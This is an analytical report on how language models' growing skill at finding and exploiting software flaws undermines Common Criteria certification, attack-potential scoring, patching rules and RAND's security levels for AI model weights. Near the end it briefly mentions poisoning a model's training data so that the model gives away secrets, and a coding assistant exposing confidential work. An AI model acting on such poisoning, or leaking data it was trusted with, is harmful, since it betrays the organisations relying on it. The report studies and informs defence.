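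But the release of a new model doesn't automatically start either procedure. For example, a product might be certified at AVA_VAN.3 with the 16-point attack from the baseline example as a residual vulnerability. A new model might then cut that attack's score to 3 without anyone reporting a new flaw. The holder has to monitor residual vulnerabilities in case the product's "operational environment" changes, but in the Common Criteria that term usually refers to the product's surroundings, not the attacker's tools. The holder also has a general duty to monitor the assurance expressed in the certificate. A strict reading of that duty would cover better attack tools, but someone would still have to act on it.

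Certification schemes also discourage developers from asking for a reassessment, because a developer who asks for one may lose the certificate, while a competitor who doesn't will probably keep theirs until it expires.

### Repairing a certified product

Every product sold under a certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. Malacario and colleagues explain that any change, even a security patch, therefore formally affects the certificate. They call maintenance "onerous" because it involves the developer, the laboratory and the certification body. The volume of work is also growing. They count about 40,700 published vulnerabilities in 2024, or 3,400 a month. By August 2026, Google's researchers were counting more than three times as many.

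Under the rules, a minor change needs only a short maintenance report, but a major one needs a re-evaluation. The December 2025 amendment added definitions of both terms. In it, the European Commission gives a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the fixes users need most urgently also need a re-evaluation. The Commission adds that several minor changes may together count as major.

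To avoid long delays, a developer can have its patching process approved in advance. The laboratory checks the update mechanism during the original evaluation. If a critical flaw turns up later, the developer can release the fix immediately and has five working days to submit it to the laboratory for re-evaluation. This arrangement would work well against attackers who study published fixes.

However, it covers only some fixes. If a newly found flaw has no critical effects but fixing it requires a major change, the certificate has to go through an ordinary review. Giving priority to critical flaws made sense when lesser flaws posed little danger by themselves, but language models are now good at combining them.

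Frequent updates would strain the system even if most were minor. A product that gets security fixes every week, as Firefox now does, would have about 260 updates during a five-year certificate. If only one in ten needed a re-evaluation, the laboratory would have to do one every ten weeks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), a law on the security of products with digital elements, makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid this by leaving the certified version alone. They must support a product and deal with its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are expected to use it if that is shorter. A certificate is also normally valid for at most five years, so a manufacturer can't refuse to fix a flaw in order to keep the certificate.

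Many companies are interested in using EUCC certificates to help show that they comply with the Act. If they use these certificates, more software that changes often will enter a scheme that certifies fixed versions.

### Certificates and new models

Some of these procedures are fast enough to keep up with attackers, while others are much slower than AI development:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A model turns a published Firefox fix into an exploit | 12 hours in the fastest case |
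| A developer submits an urgent fix to the laboratory | within 5 working days |
| A certificate stays suspended | normally up to 42 days |
| Anthropic follows Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview | about 2 months |
| Open-weight models catch up with the best closed models in cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Endorsed smartcard rules become binding | more than 9 months |
| A certificate expires | up to 5 years |

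Anthropic's models became far better at writing exploits in those two months. The authorities could not have revised the smartcard rules in that time even if everyone had agreed on the new points.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. If that trend held for five years, models would complete tasks about 180 times as long. If models could do an hour of expert work when a product was certified, later models could do a month of it by the time the product's five-year certificate expired. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but even 16 months of the same trend would bring a fourfold increase.

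Certification bodies could respond to this without a change in the law. Five years is only the maximum, and the Commission tells them to choose a period that suits the product. They could give one-year certificates to software that attackers can reach over a network and longer ones to chips that an attacker has to open. On the same trend, task length would grow less than threefold in a year. But with shorter certificates, laboratories would need enough staff to do more evaluations.

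### The 2026 conference in Rome

The people who write, apply and pay for Common Criteria evaluations meet each year at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC). The 2026 conference, held in Rome from September 28 to October 1, had 14 sessions with AI or language models in their titles, including a keynote from the network equipment maker Cisco on modernising the Common Criteria. The organisers published the abstracts beforehand, so they show what speakers planned to discuss, not what was decided.

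One ICCC panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, planned to address the scoring problem directly. Its abstract lists the "calculation of attack potential" among the things AI is reshaping. The panellists came from certification organisations in Italy and Japan, a testing laboratory, and the chip company Qualcomm.

The abstract also mentions new ISO standards, but at least one of them rates attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI. According to the ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the project ISO/IEC 25959 applies attack potential to products based on deep learning. Eight national standards bodies supported the project.

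Two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, warn in *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026) that developers who use AI are making products too complex for human evaluators to understand with the resources of a normal evaluation. They also warn that patching has become less effective because attackers can use AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions within minutes. If both points are right, evaluators will miss more flaws, and fixing those flaws later will protect fewer users. The officials say they will identify the risks, but their abstract proposes no new method.

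Mirko Malacario, whose work on scoring appears above, also works at ACN. In his ICCC talk, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), he asked whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way. He answered that roles and processes will evolve, but AI will not replace them.

Some less prominent talks may matter more in practice. The chipmaker NXP proposed moving away from "certify before patching", and Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, reported on using a new ISO method for patch management. BSI also gave a talk on a technical domain for software. The two existing domains, for smartcards and for devices with security boxes, each have their own attack-potential rules. A software domain would be a natural place for rules on language models.

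Another speaker planned to discuss what fuzzing should mean in certification, even though Google had by then been running OSS-Fuzz for almost ten years. Schemes may therefore take a long time to agree on how to use language models.

### ENISA and the national agencies

In July 2026, ENISA (2026) published its view of cybersecurity and the most advanced AI models. The paper covers patching, incident response and product security. It contains no recommendations about the EUCC or attack potential, although ENISA also publishes the scheme's scoring rules.

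ENISA writes that organisations can no longer treat low-risk vulnerabilities as harmless, because attackers can chain them into working exploits. If ENISA is right, certification bodies should go back to the residual vulnerabilities recorded for certified products and score them in combination.

ENISA also quotes a warning from the Dutch cybersecurity centre that autonomous agents remove the defender's advantage of "private discovery". This advantage protects products with residual vulnerabilities that only the developer and the laboratory know about.

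The paper also describes an "authority gap" between attackers, who may need only minutes, and the people who approve changes inside an organisation, who take much longer. ENISA thinks providers of critical services may have to install patches automatically, even though a bad patch could cause an outage. Re-evaluating a certified product adds another approval. The EUCC's urgent route removes this delay for critical flaws, but only if the developer had its patching process approved in advance.

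One company told ENISA that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026. It then found about 500 a day with the newest AI tools. If even a small share of such vulnerabilities were in certified products, laboratories would struggle to assess them one by one.

ENISA expected open-weight models to reach the capabilities of the leading models in 9 to 12 months. Measurements published later in the year put the gap at 4 to 7 months, so authorities that planned around ENISA's figure have less time than they thought.

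ENISA recommends that national authorities learn to evaluate products that contain AI, and some have started. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, presented a proposal for such evaluations in Rome. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre has developed its own method, according to CCN-CERT's *El Centro Criptológico Nacional desarrolla una metodología de evaluación de seguridad*. Both efforts are useful, but they address products that contain AI, and a firewall without any is just as exposed to an attacker who uses a language model. The conference programme also listed general updates from BSI, ANSSI and NIAP, which runs the American scheme.

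### Can evaluators use the same tools?

Laboratories could keep up better if they searched products with the same models that attackers use. The first obstacle is confidentiality, because developers give laboratories their source code and design documents on the condition that nobody else sees them. If an evaluator pastes that material into a cloud model, the company that runs the model receives it.

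The rules are strictest for chips and other high-assurance products. The December 2025 amendment that updated the smartcard rules also made a new version of the Minimum Site Security Requirements binding. *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (ICCC, 2026), an abstract for a talk by Qualcomm's Dan O'Loughlin, says these requirements isolate the most sensitive design information so strictly that they effectively rule out cloud services and advanced AI tools. Yet evaluators urgently need large cloud-based models. A developer may therefore be unable to run the best bug-finding tools on its own design, while an attacker can run them on whatever they extract from the finished product.

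The conflict is real, even though Qualcomm would benefit from looser rules. Under ENISA's existing smartcard rules, reviewers can usually see the most closely held information only on the developer's premises. Relaxing the isolation would also create a new risk, since a leak from the AI provider could expose the designs of many products at once.

A laboratory can avoid the cloud by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and one talk in Rome was about using local models in certification work. Any attacker can download the same model, but the laboratory also has the source code and design documents. It would still be some months behind attackers with access to the best closed models, though its better information might partly make up for that.

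The second obstacle is reliability. In the ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), the German laboratory TÜVIT promised examples of successes and failures from its own work, and named reproducibility as a particular concern. A flaw is easy to reproduce once the model has produced an input that triggers it. But a product passes when evaluators find no attack that is easy enough, and a second run of the same model might find one. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, for example, took about 1,000 runs. Two laboratories could therefore use the same model on the same product and reach different verdicts.

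Human evaluators disagree too, but a laboratory can ask them years later what they did. A cloud model's provider may have changed or withdrawn it by the time the product needs reassessment, when the laboratory is supposed to reuse its earlier results. A local copy of a model solves this problem because the laboratory can keep it for as long as the certificate lasts.

The Rome panel also listed a possible loss of evaluators' skills. Evaluators estimate how much time and expertise an attacker would need, a skill they learn partly by attacking products themselves. If a model carries out most of the attacks, new evaluators will get less of that practice and may find it harder to tell when the model has missed something.

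## Could assurance be stated in machine effort, or in proof, instead?

If models carry out most of the attacks in an evaluation, a certificate could report what they did. It might read: "Model M, with tools T, spent $20,000 searching version 2.1 on December 1, 2026, and found no exploitable flaw." Nobody would have to estimate how long a human expert would need. The scale would also distinguish between low-effort flaws that the points table can't separate, such as one found in a $50 run and one that takes a $20,000 search. A $1,000 search would probably find the first and miss the second.

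Other proposals keep a score but add a question about automation, or stop counting effort and try to prove that certain attacks can't work.

### What a clean search proves

Suppose a laboratory runs a model 300 times on a product, always with the same tools and instructions, and no run finds a flaw. If *p* is the chance that a single run succeeds, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

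But an attacker can make more than 300 runs. If *p* is just under 1%, the product could pass the laboratory's search, yet an attacker who makes 1,000 runs would succeed with a probability of about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The true chance per run might be far lower than 1%, or zero, but 300 clean runs can't show that.

The laboratory could instead start from the attacker's budget and work out how many clean runs it needs. For an attacker with 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence:

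| Highest acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds | Clean runs needed | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 4,300 | $86,000 |
| 10% | about 28,400 | $570,000 |
| 5% | about 58,400 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | about 298,000 | $6 million |

The attacker in this table spends $20,000, at $20 per run, which is roughly what each run cost in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that defenders have to spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill for a model. By the table's arithmetic, the laboratory has to spend about 28 times as much as the attacker before it can promise that the attack will probably fail nine times out of ten.

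The developer's spending also removes flaws that attackers could have used. Strictly, though, the count of clean runs restarts after each fix, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

The calculation also treats all runs as interchangeable. If a laboratory spreads its runs over different files, as Anthropic did, 300 runs might mean ten on each of 30 files. Ten clean runs on one file show only that the chance of finding a flaw there is below 26% per run. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which is about the safety of AI agents rather than of products, describes a similar problem. Its recorded runs came in clusters of several per task, and there was no information on how often each task would occur in real use, so the runs couldn't establish a limit on the risk, however many were clean. Special methods for estimating rare failures don't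 solve this problem, because they guarantee a minimum for the chance of failure and a certificate needs a maximum.

### Is the machine the cheapest attacker?

A statement about machine effort also leaves out human attackers, who may be cheaper. Breunig's argument draws on a UK AI Security Institute test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, at about $12,500 per attempt, or about $42,000 per success. Even at $500 an hour, an expert would have cost $10,000 for those 20 hours. A certificate that priced this attack only in machine effort would have overstated its cost about fourfold.

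That comparison dates from April 2026 and was out of date by July. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by then four publicly released closed models had completed the same attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10. If an attempt still cost $12,500, the best model's successes would cost about $18,000 each.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, objects to comparing the search for software flaws with proof of work, the method by which Bitcoin's computers compete to solve a puzzle. Anyone who keeps trying will eventually solve such a puzzle, so the side with more computing power wins. With software flaws, he argues, repeated runs of one model eventually stop producing new ideas about the code. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence, not the number of runs.

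In a hypothetical case, model A finds a flaw in one run out of 10,000, and the newer model B finds it in one out of 50. A laboratory that makes 300 runs with model A before issuing a certificate has a 97% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who then makes 100 runs with model B, for perhaps $2,000, has an 87% chance of finding it. Real differences between models can also be very large, as the jump from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits showed. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, including those on Firefox and on the programs in OSS-Fuzz.

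So the date and the name of the model matter more than the amount of money. They may also become outdated faster than the earlier eight-month doubling time suggests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports a later estimate by the UK institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, even before Mythos Preview. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

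On the other hand, a laboratory that has built the test environment can easily repeat a machine search whenever a stronger model appears, with much less staff time than a new evaluation takes. At $20,000 a search and six new models a year, this would cost $600,000 over a five-year certificate, which is a lot for a small developer. But the public would learn within days of a model's release whether the claim still held. The laboratory would have to save everything needed for a fair repeat, including the instructions, the tools, and a record of whether the model saw the source code.

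### Estimating what the search has missed

A laboratory can get more out of a search than the bare fact that it found nothing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who have to guess how many species they have not yet seen. If many of the species in a sample of insects appear only once, the next insect may well belong to a new one. If every species has turned up dozens of times, a new one is unlikely. The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this:

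chance that the next observation is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations.

For a fuzzer, each input is an observation, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library, with a sanitizer to catch memory errors:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Expected wait for a new path |
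|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | about 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | about 15 minutes |

An input that triggers an undiscovered crash would also count as a new species. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a flaw, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also explains. After a week, AFL had covered an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach and had found no crashes.

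If every input were an independent draw, dividing 3 by the number of clean inputs would give a much lower limit, about 0.02 in a million after 24 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is useful instead for showing whether the search is still reaching new behaviour. At 12 hours, a researcher who saw a new path every minute and a half would have had good reason to continue.

The same count could work for a language model. If 1,000 runs find 40 different flaws, 15 of which appear in only one run each, the chance that the next run finds a new flaw is about 15 / 1,000, or 1.5%, and the laboratory should keep going. But if 300 runs find nothing, the formula gives 0 / 300 = 0, which is useless as a measure of risk. The laboratory would need to count something more common, as Böhme did with paths, and might use the suspected flaws that the model investigated and rejected.

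Even a good estimate applies only to the tool that produced it. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate by changing its sample files. Similarly, an ecologist who sets traps on the forest floor can estimate how many ground insects are missing from the sample, but learns little about the insects in the treetops. A better model can reach inputs that AFL cannot.

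Böhme's data includes a small example of how this goes wrong. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code, and the method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after another five minutes. It reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer adapts its search to what it finds and had made a sudden advance. Most of his other predictions were within about a percentage point. Researchers are still working out how far to trust such methods. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a test of them seven years after Böhme's paper.

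### Scores that ask about automation

The severity score CVSS has included a question about automation since version 4.0. *Automatable (CVSS)*, by the Carnegie Mellon University vulnerability centre CERT/CC, defines the answer as "yes" only if attackers can reliably automate all four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and setting it off.

The answer doesn't affect the severity score. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that this group of metrics only adds information. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) doesn't fill in these metrics.

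The same question has real consequences elsewhere. CERT/CC also uses it in SSVC, a method for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the US cybersecurity agency adopted it in June 2026 for a directive to federal agencies. In announcing the directive, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadlines. For flaws that attackers are not yet known to use, they are:

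| The flaw | Deadline if attackers can't automate it | Deadline if they can |
|---|---|---|
| On a publicly exposed system, gives total control | 14 days | 3 days |
| On a publicly exposed system, gives partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| On any other system | next major upgrade | 60 days |

FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires matching rules from December 7, 2026. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has carried CISA's SSVC data since June, according to ISMS.online's *The NVD pullback should prompt a resilience approach to vulnerability management*.

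Whether an attacker could automate exploitation of a vulnerability is much easier to judge than how many months an expert would need. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* tells analysts to sketch how an attacker could automate each step, stopping at the first step they can't see how to automate. The sketch must account for widely used defences but needn't be working code. The answer reflects what is plausible at the time, and an analyst with no information should assume "yes". Certification bodies could use the same test to decide which residual vulnerabilities to review first.

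A test of whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw couldn't replace a rating. The test applies only to known flaws, so it doesn't cover those that evaluators missed. It also has only two answers, and "yes" will become less useful to buyers as models learn to adapt attacks to new targets and the answer applies to more flaws.

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, designed a score specifically for attacks that use AI. For each of the same four steps, the analyst asks up to three questions:

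| Question | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does a ready-made AI tool or model exist for this step? | 0 |
| If not, does a data set exist for training one? | 1 |
| If not, can the attacker generate such data automatically? | 2 |
| (none of these) | 3 |

A low score means little effort, and a flaw's overall score is the lowest score of any step. Mehra and colleagues score a flaw in the login page of some service-desk software. Finding websites that use the software scores 2, because the attacker would have to collect data and train a model. Writing and sending the malicious request each score 0, because a language model can help with both. The overall score is therefore 0, so the flaw counts as easy to attack with AI.

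The minimum is an odd measure of effort, because an attacker has to get through every step. If AI makes three steps trivial but is useless for the fourth, the attack is still hard, yet it scores 0. CERT/CC's rule would instead answer "no" for the same flaw, because attackers can't automate all four steps. Mehra and colleagues defend the minimum as a worst case, arguing that help with one step already makes the flaw more exposed, and they allow analysts to use a weighted average.

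The score in Mehra and colleagues' second example depends heavily on which steps the analyst leaves out. In this example, a network switch crashes when a logged-in user types a certain command. They give finding a suitable switch a score of 3 and skip the other steps, partly because training an AI to type one command makes no sense. But a language model could easily type it, and scoring that step would have changed the total from 3 to 0, the other end of the scale.

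The questions also date from when an attacker needed a separate model for each task. With general-purpose models, the answer to the first question is "yes" for almost every step performed on a computer, so most flaws would now score 0. Mehra and colleagues write that nobody has yet checked the method against real attacks.

### Risk models built on AI benchmarks

A more ambitious approach estimates how much damage attackers would do with a model of a given ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, for attacks ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each multiplies four estimates:

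yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, so small improvements at each step compound. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 80%, the whole attack succeeds 32.8% of the time, about four times as often.

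Murray and colleagues tied these estimates to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Experts looked at a puzzle and estimated how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed if the attacker had an AI that could solve that puzzle. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score is enough to look up the new risk without asking the experts again. That would be much faster than the nine months it took to put a small revision of the smartcard rules into force.

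The estimates are weak. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both people and models estimated, they broadly agreed on the chances of success, but the people expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The models sometimes even predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder puzzles. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

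Once models solve every task in a benchmark, a risk model based on it can't reflect any further progress. The best scores that Murray and colleagues used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, but the newest models had already saturated the UK institute's own cyber tests by the time of The Decoder's report.

A more basic problem for product certification is that these models describe a type of attack on a type of victim, while a certificate covers one version of one product. The models also include the numbers of attackers and attempts, which depend on motivation, and the Common Criteria deliberately left motivation out of the score. An evaluator might use the part that links a benchmark to the chance of success, but would still need evidence about the particular product.

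### What a proof covers

Unlike all the measures so far, a mathematical proof doesn't change when a better model appears. If a proof shows that no input can make a program write outside its memory, no model will find such an input, whatever its budget.

The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. A kernel decides which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory, so a flaw there can undo every other protection. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) discusses a proof from around 2013 that seL4 enforces a given policy on which programs can read or change which data. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has 200,000.

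Four years after the proof, the Spectre attack broke the guarantee of confidentiality. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When those instructions depend on a secret, they slightly change how long later operations take, and an attacker who measures the time can work out the secret. The mathematics was correct, but the proof covered only what programs could read and write, not how long the processor took.

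Böhme explains that a proof guarantees certain properties in a model of the system, provided that certain assumptions are true. Attackers can look for flaws in the properties, the model or the assumptions. For example, the specification may omit a property because nobody has thought of it. Google's Markup tool for Android left the cropped-out part of an image in the file, so anyone who received a cropped photo of a credit card might recover the rest. A proof that the tool displayed the right part of the image would have been correct but would not have prevented this leak.

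The proof may also cover something other than the finished product. In 2017 a thief stole $31 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw in a program whose underlying protocol had a formal proof, as Böhme mentioned in his 2018 paper. The hardware may also behave differently from what was assumed in the proof. RowHammer attacks, for example, change data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells.

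Side channels are especially hard to rule out. After Spectre, one could require that seL4's timing not depend on secrets, but Böhme points out that this requirement has to cover every shortcut in the processor that might affect timing, including those in future processors. EUCLEAK was also a timing flaw, so a proof that Infineon's library calculated the right answers would not have caught it.

### Could AI make proofs affordable?

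The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of code. At that ratio, a million-line program would need 23 million lines of proof, which is why people have mostly verified small, critical pieces of software.

Language models can write machine-checked proofs, and this is a good task for them because their mistakes do little harm. A separate program, the proof checker, tests every step and rejects a proof that doesn't hold, so nobody has to read failed proofs the way maintainers have to sort through false bug reports. A model could also repair the proof whenever the developer changes the code, which would matter a great deal for products updated weekly.

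The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is worth proving. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may prove something true but useless, such as that a login function always returns either "yes" or "no". Somebody who understands the product still has to read the specification and compare it with what users need. That work should grow much more slowly than the proof, since a specification can be far shorter. If proofs become much easier to produce, the work will remain and the processor will be no more trustworthy, so the quality of specifications and hardware will probably become the main limit on how much assurance a proof gives.

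### Removing flaws without a full proof

Developers can get part of the benefit of a proof from the programming language. Böhme writes that undefined behaviour, particularly memory errors, accounts for the largest class of security flaws today. A memory-safe language such as Rust rejects or stops code that breaks its rules for using memory. FFmpeg's 16-year-old memory error would at worst have caused a crash in ordinary Rust code.

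A certificate could state that all of a product's code is in the safe part of a memory-safe language, and an evaluator could check this without estimating anyone's effort. But the claim would cover only memory-safety flaws. Log4Shell, one of the worst vulnerabilities of recent years, was in a program written in Java, a memory-safe language. The program treated text from strangers as an instruction to fetch and run code. The service-desk login page had the same kind of flaw, because it passed a visitor's text to the database as a command.

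Removing code works against every class of flaw. The document viewer with the vulnerable DjVu library, for example, would have been safer without it, and few people need the format. If an attacker can expect to find four flaws in a product, and flaws occur independently, the chance that there are none to find is about 2%. If the developer removes three quarters of the code that strangers can reach and the flaws fall in proportion, the expected number drops to one and the chance of none rises to 37%. Removing features can therefore help as much as another expensive search, and the benefit remains when a new model comes out.

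A developer can isolate the code that has to stay by dividing it into compartments and letting a small kernel control what passes between them, so that a flaw in the video player doesn't expose the passwords. The developer then needs the strongest evidence only for the kernel, which may be small enough to prove correct.

Böhme doubts that any method will permanently establish that a system is secure, and argues that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. He recommends looking for attacks that succeed despite a defence, then correcting the defence or the proof as well as the product. The Common Criteria already allow for some of this doubt, since EAL7, the highest assurance level, requires a formally verified design but also includes AVA_VAN.5, which requires evaluators to attack the finished product and score any attacks that succeed.

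## Do the security levels used for AI laboratories rest on the same assumption?

AI companies also have to decide how strong an attacker they should be able to stop. Their most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The best-known security scale for weights describes attackers directly, as people with a certain amount of time, skill and money, instead of using a points table. It therefore depends on human effort at least as much as the Common Criteria do.

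### Five attackers and five levels

RAND (2024) published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and five matching classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). A laboratory at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attacker, and so on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions in a follow-up report on protecting the know-how behind AI models:

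| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Access and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited security expertise | several days | $1,000 | none |
| OC2 | one, broadly capable in security | several weeks | $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure |
| OC3, insider | for example, a senior researcher | – | far less than the ten | access to sensitive systems |
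| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Defences against a method are required from the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a laboratory needs defences against them only from SL4 up.

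RAND's scale includes the number of attackers and their budget, while the Common Criteria points table leaves out both. Under the Common Criteria, an attack that takes ten experts in the same field three months scores the same 16 points as one that takes a single expert three months.

### Which laboratories use the scale?

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, a later version reserved Security Level 4, the framework's highest, for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI.

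The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, sets a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this level is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND puts both kinds of attacker in OC3, so Level 2+ seems to fall between SL2 and SL3.

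Other companies describe attackers to define when they consider a model's hacking skills dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares its members' thresholds. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it materially helps a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Microsoft has several thresholds, mostly for attackers of low to medium skill. OpenAI's thresholds don't require a human attacker, since a model can reach them by automating a whole attack.

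These thresholds assume that a model can give a novice some of an expert's abilities, but RAND's attacker classes describe people without that help. A company that uses both may therefore judge its model dangerous because it makes weak attackers strong, yet plan the model's security as if attackers had no such help.

### One person with the output of a team

The search from the rescoring example, 1,000 three-hour runs at $20 each, is hard to place on RAND's scale. One person can start all the runs at once and have the results the same day, so it is an OC1 operation by headcount and elapsed time. But the runs total 3,000 hours, about 17 months of full-time work, and cost $20,000. Both figures exceed the OC2 limits, so the search belongs in OC3 by labour and money.

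The budget is probably the best guide here, because an attacker has to pay for machine work as well as human work. But $1,000 buys more machine work every year, and by April 2026 it already covered the cost of one of Anthropic's Linux exploits.

A defender of the scale can argue from its wording that SL3 still means what it did. RAND defines each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of the people described, and says this definition takes precedence over the class's title. One person who achieves as much as ten professionals is therefore an OC3 attacker.

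That is correct, but automated discovery changes who belongs in each class. RAND describes SL2 as enough against most individual professional hackers, and a laboratory that chose it for that reason may now need SL3 to stop some of them. There may also be many more OC3 attackers. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of a breach rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

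The scale also assumes that a stronger class can do everything a weaker one can. Models break this order because they improve only some abilities. An amateur with a strong model may find software flaws as well as an OC4 team does, but still has nobody to plant a device in a data centre. Rating this person OC1 underrates the software attack, while rating them OC4 would make the laboratory pay for possibly unnecessary defences against spies.

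This matters most at SL4. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It asks for four at SL4 because, it says, states have large stocks of zero-days and other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers let 1% of attacks through and four let 0.01% through. If a model raises the chance to 50% per layer, two layers let 25% through, four about 6%, and eight 0.4%. These figures are too optimistic if the same model can find flaws in every layer for the same reason, because the layers are then not independent.

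RAND also warned against judging a state's abilities by what an attack would cost from scratch. A state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them at little extra cost. Anyone who rents a model now has a similar advantage, since the AI company has paid for the training.

### Has anyone revised the attacker classes?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged, although they extend the list of attack methods to 44. They held their main workshop in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They discuss leaks through AI, where a coding assistant with broad access might show confidential work to an employee who isn't allowed to see it, or an attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model gives secrets away. Neither case changes how much an OC1 or OC2 attacker can do.

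*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out detailed requirements for the top level, also keeps RAND's description of the attacker as one of the world's most capable institutions. This definition should stay useful longer than the others, because the threshold of "years ahead of the public state of the art" rises as the state of the art advances.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, expects less-resourced attackers to be "increasingly empowered by AI models themselves".

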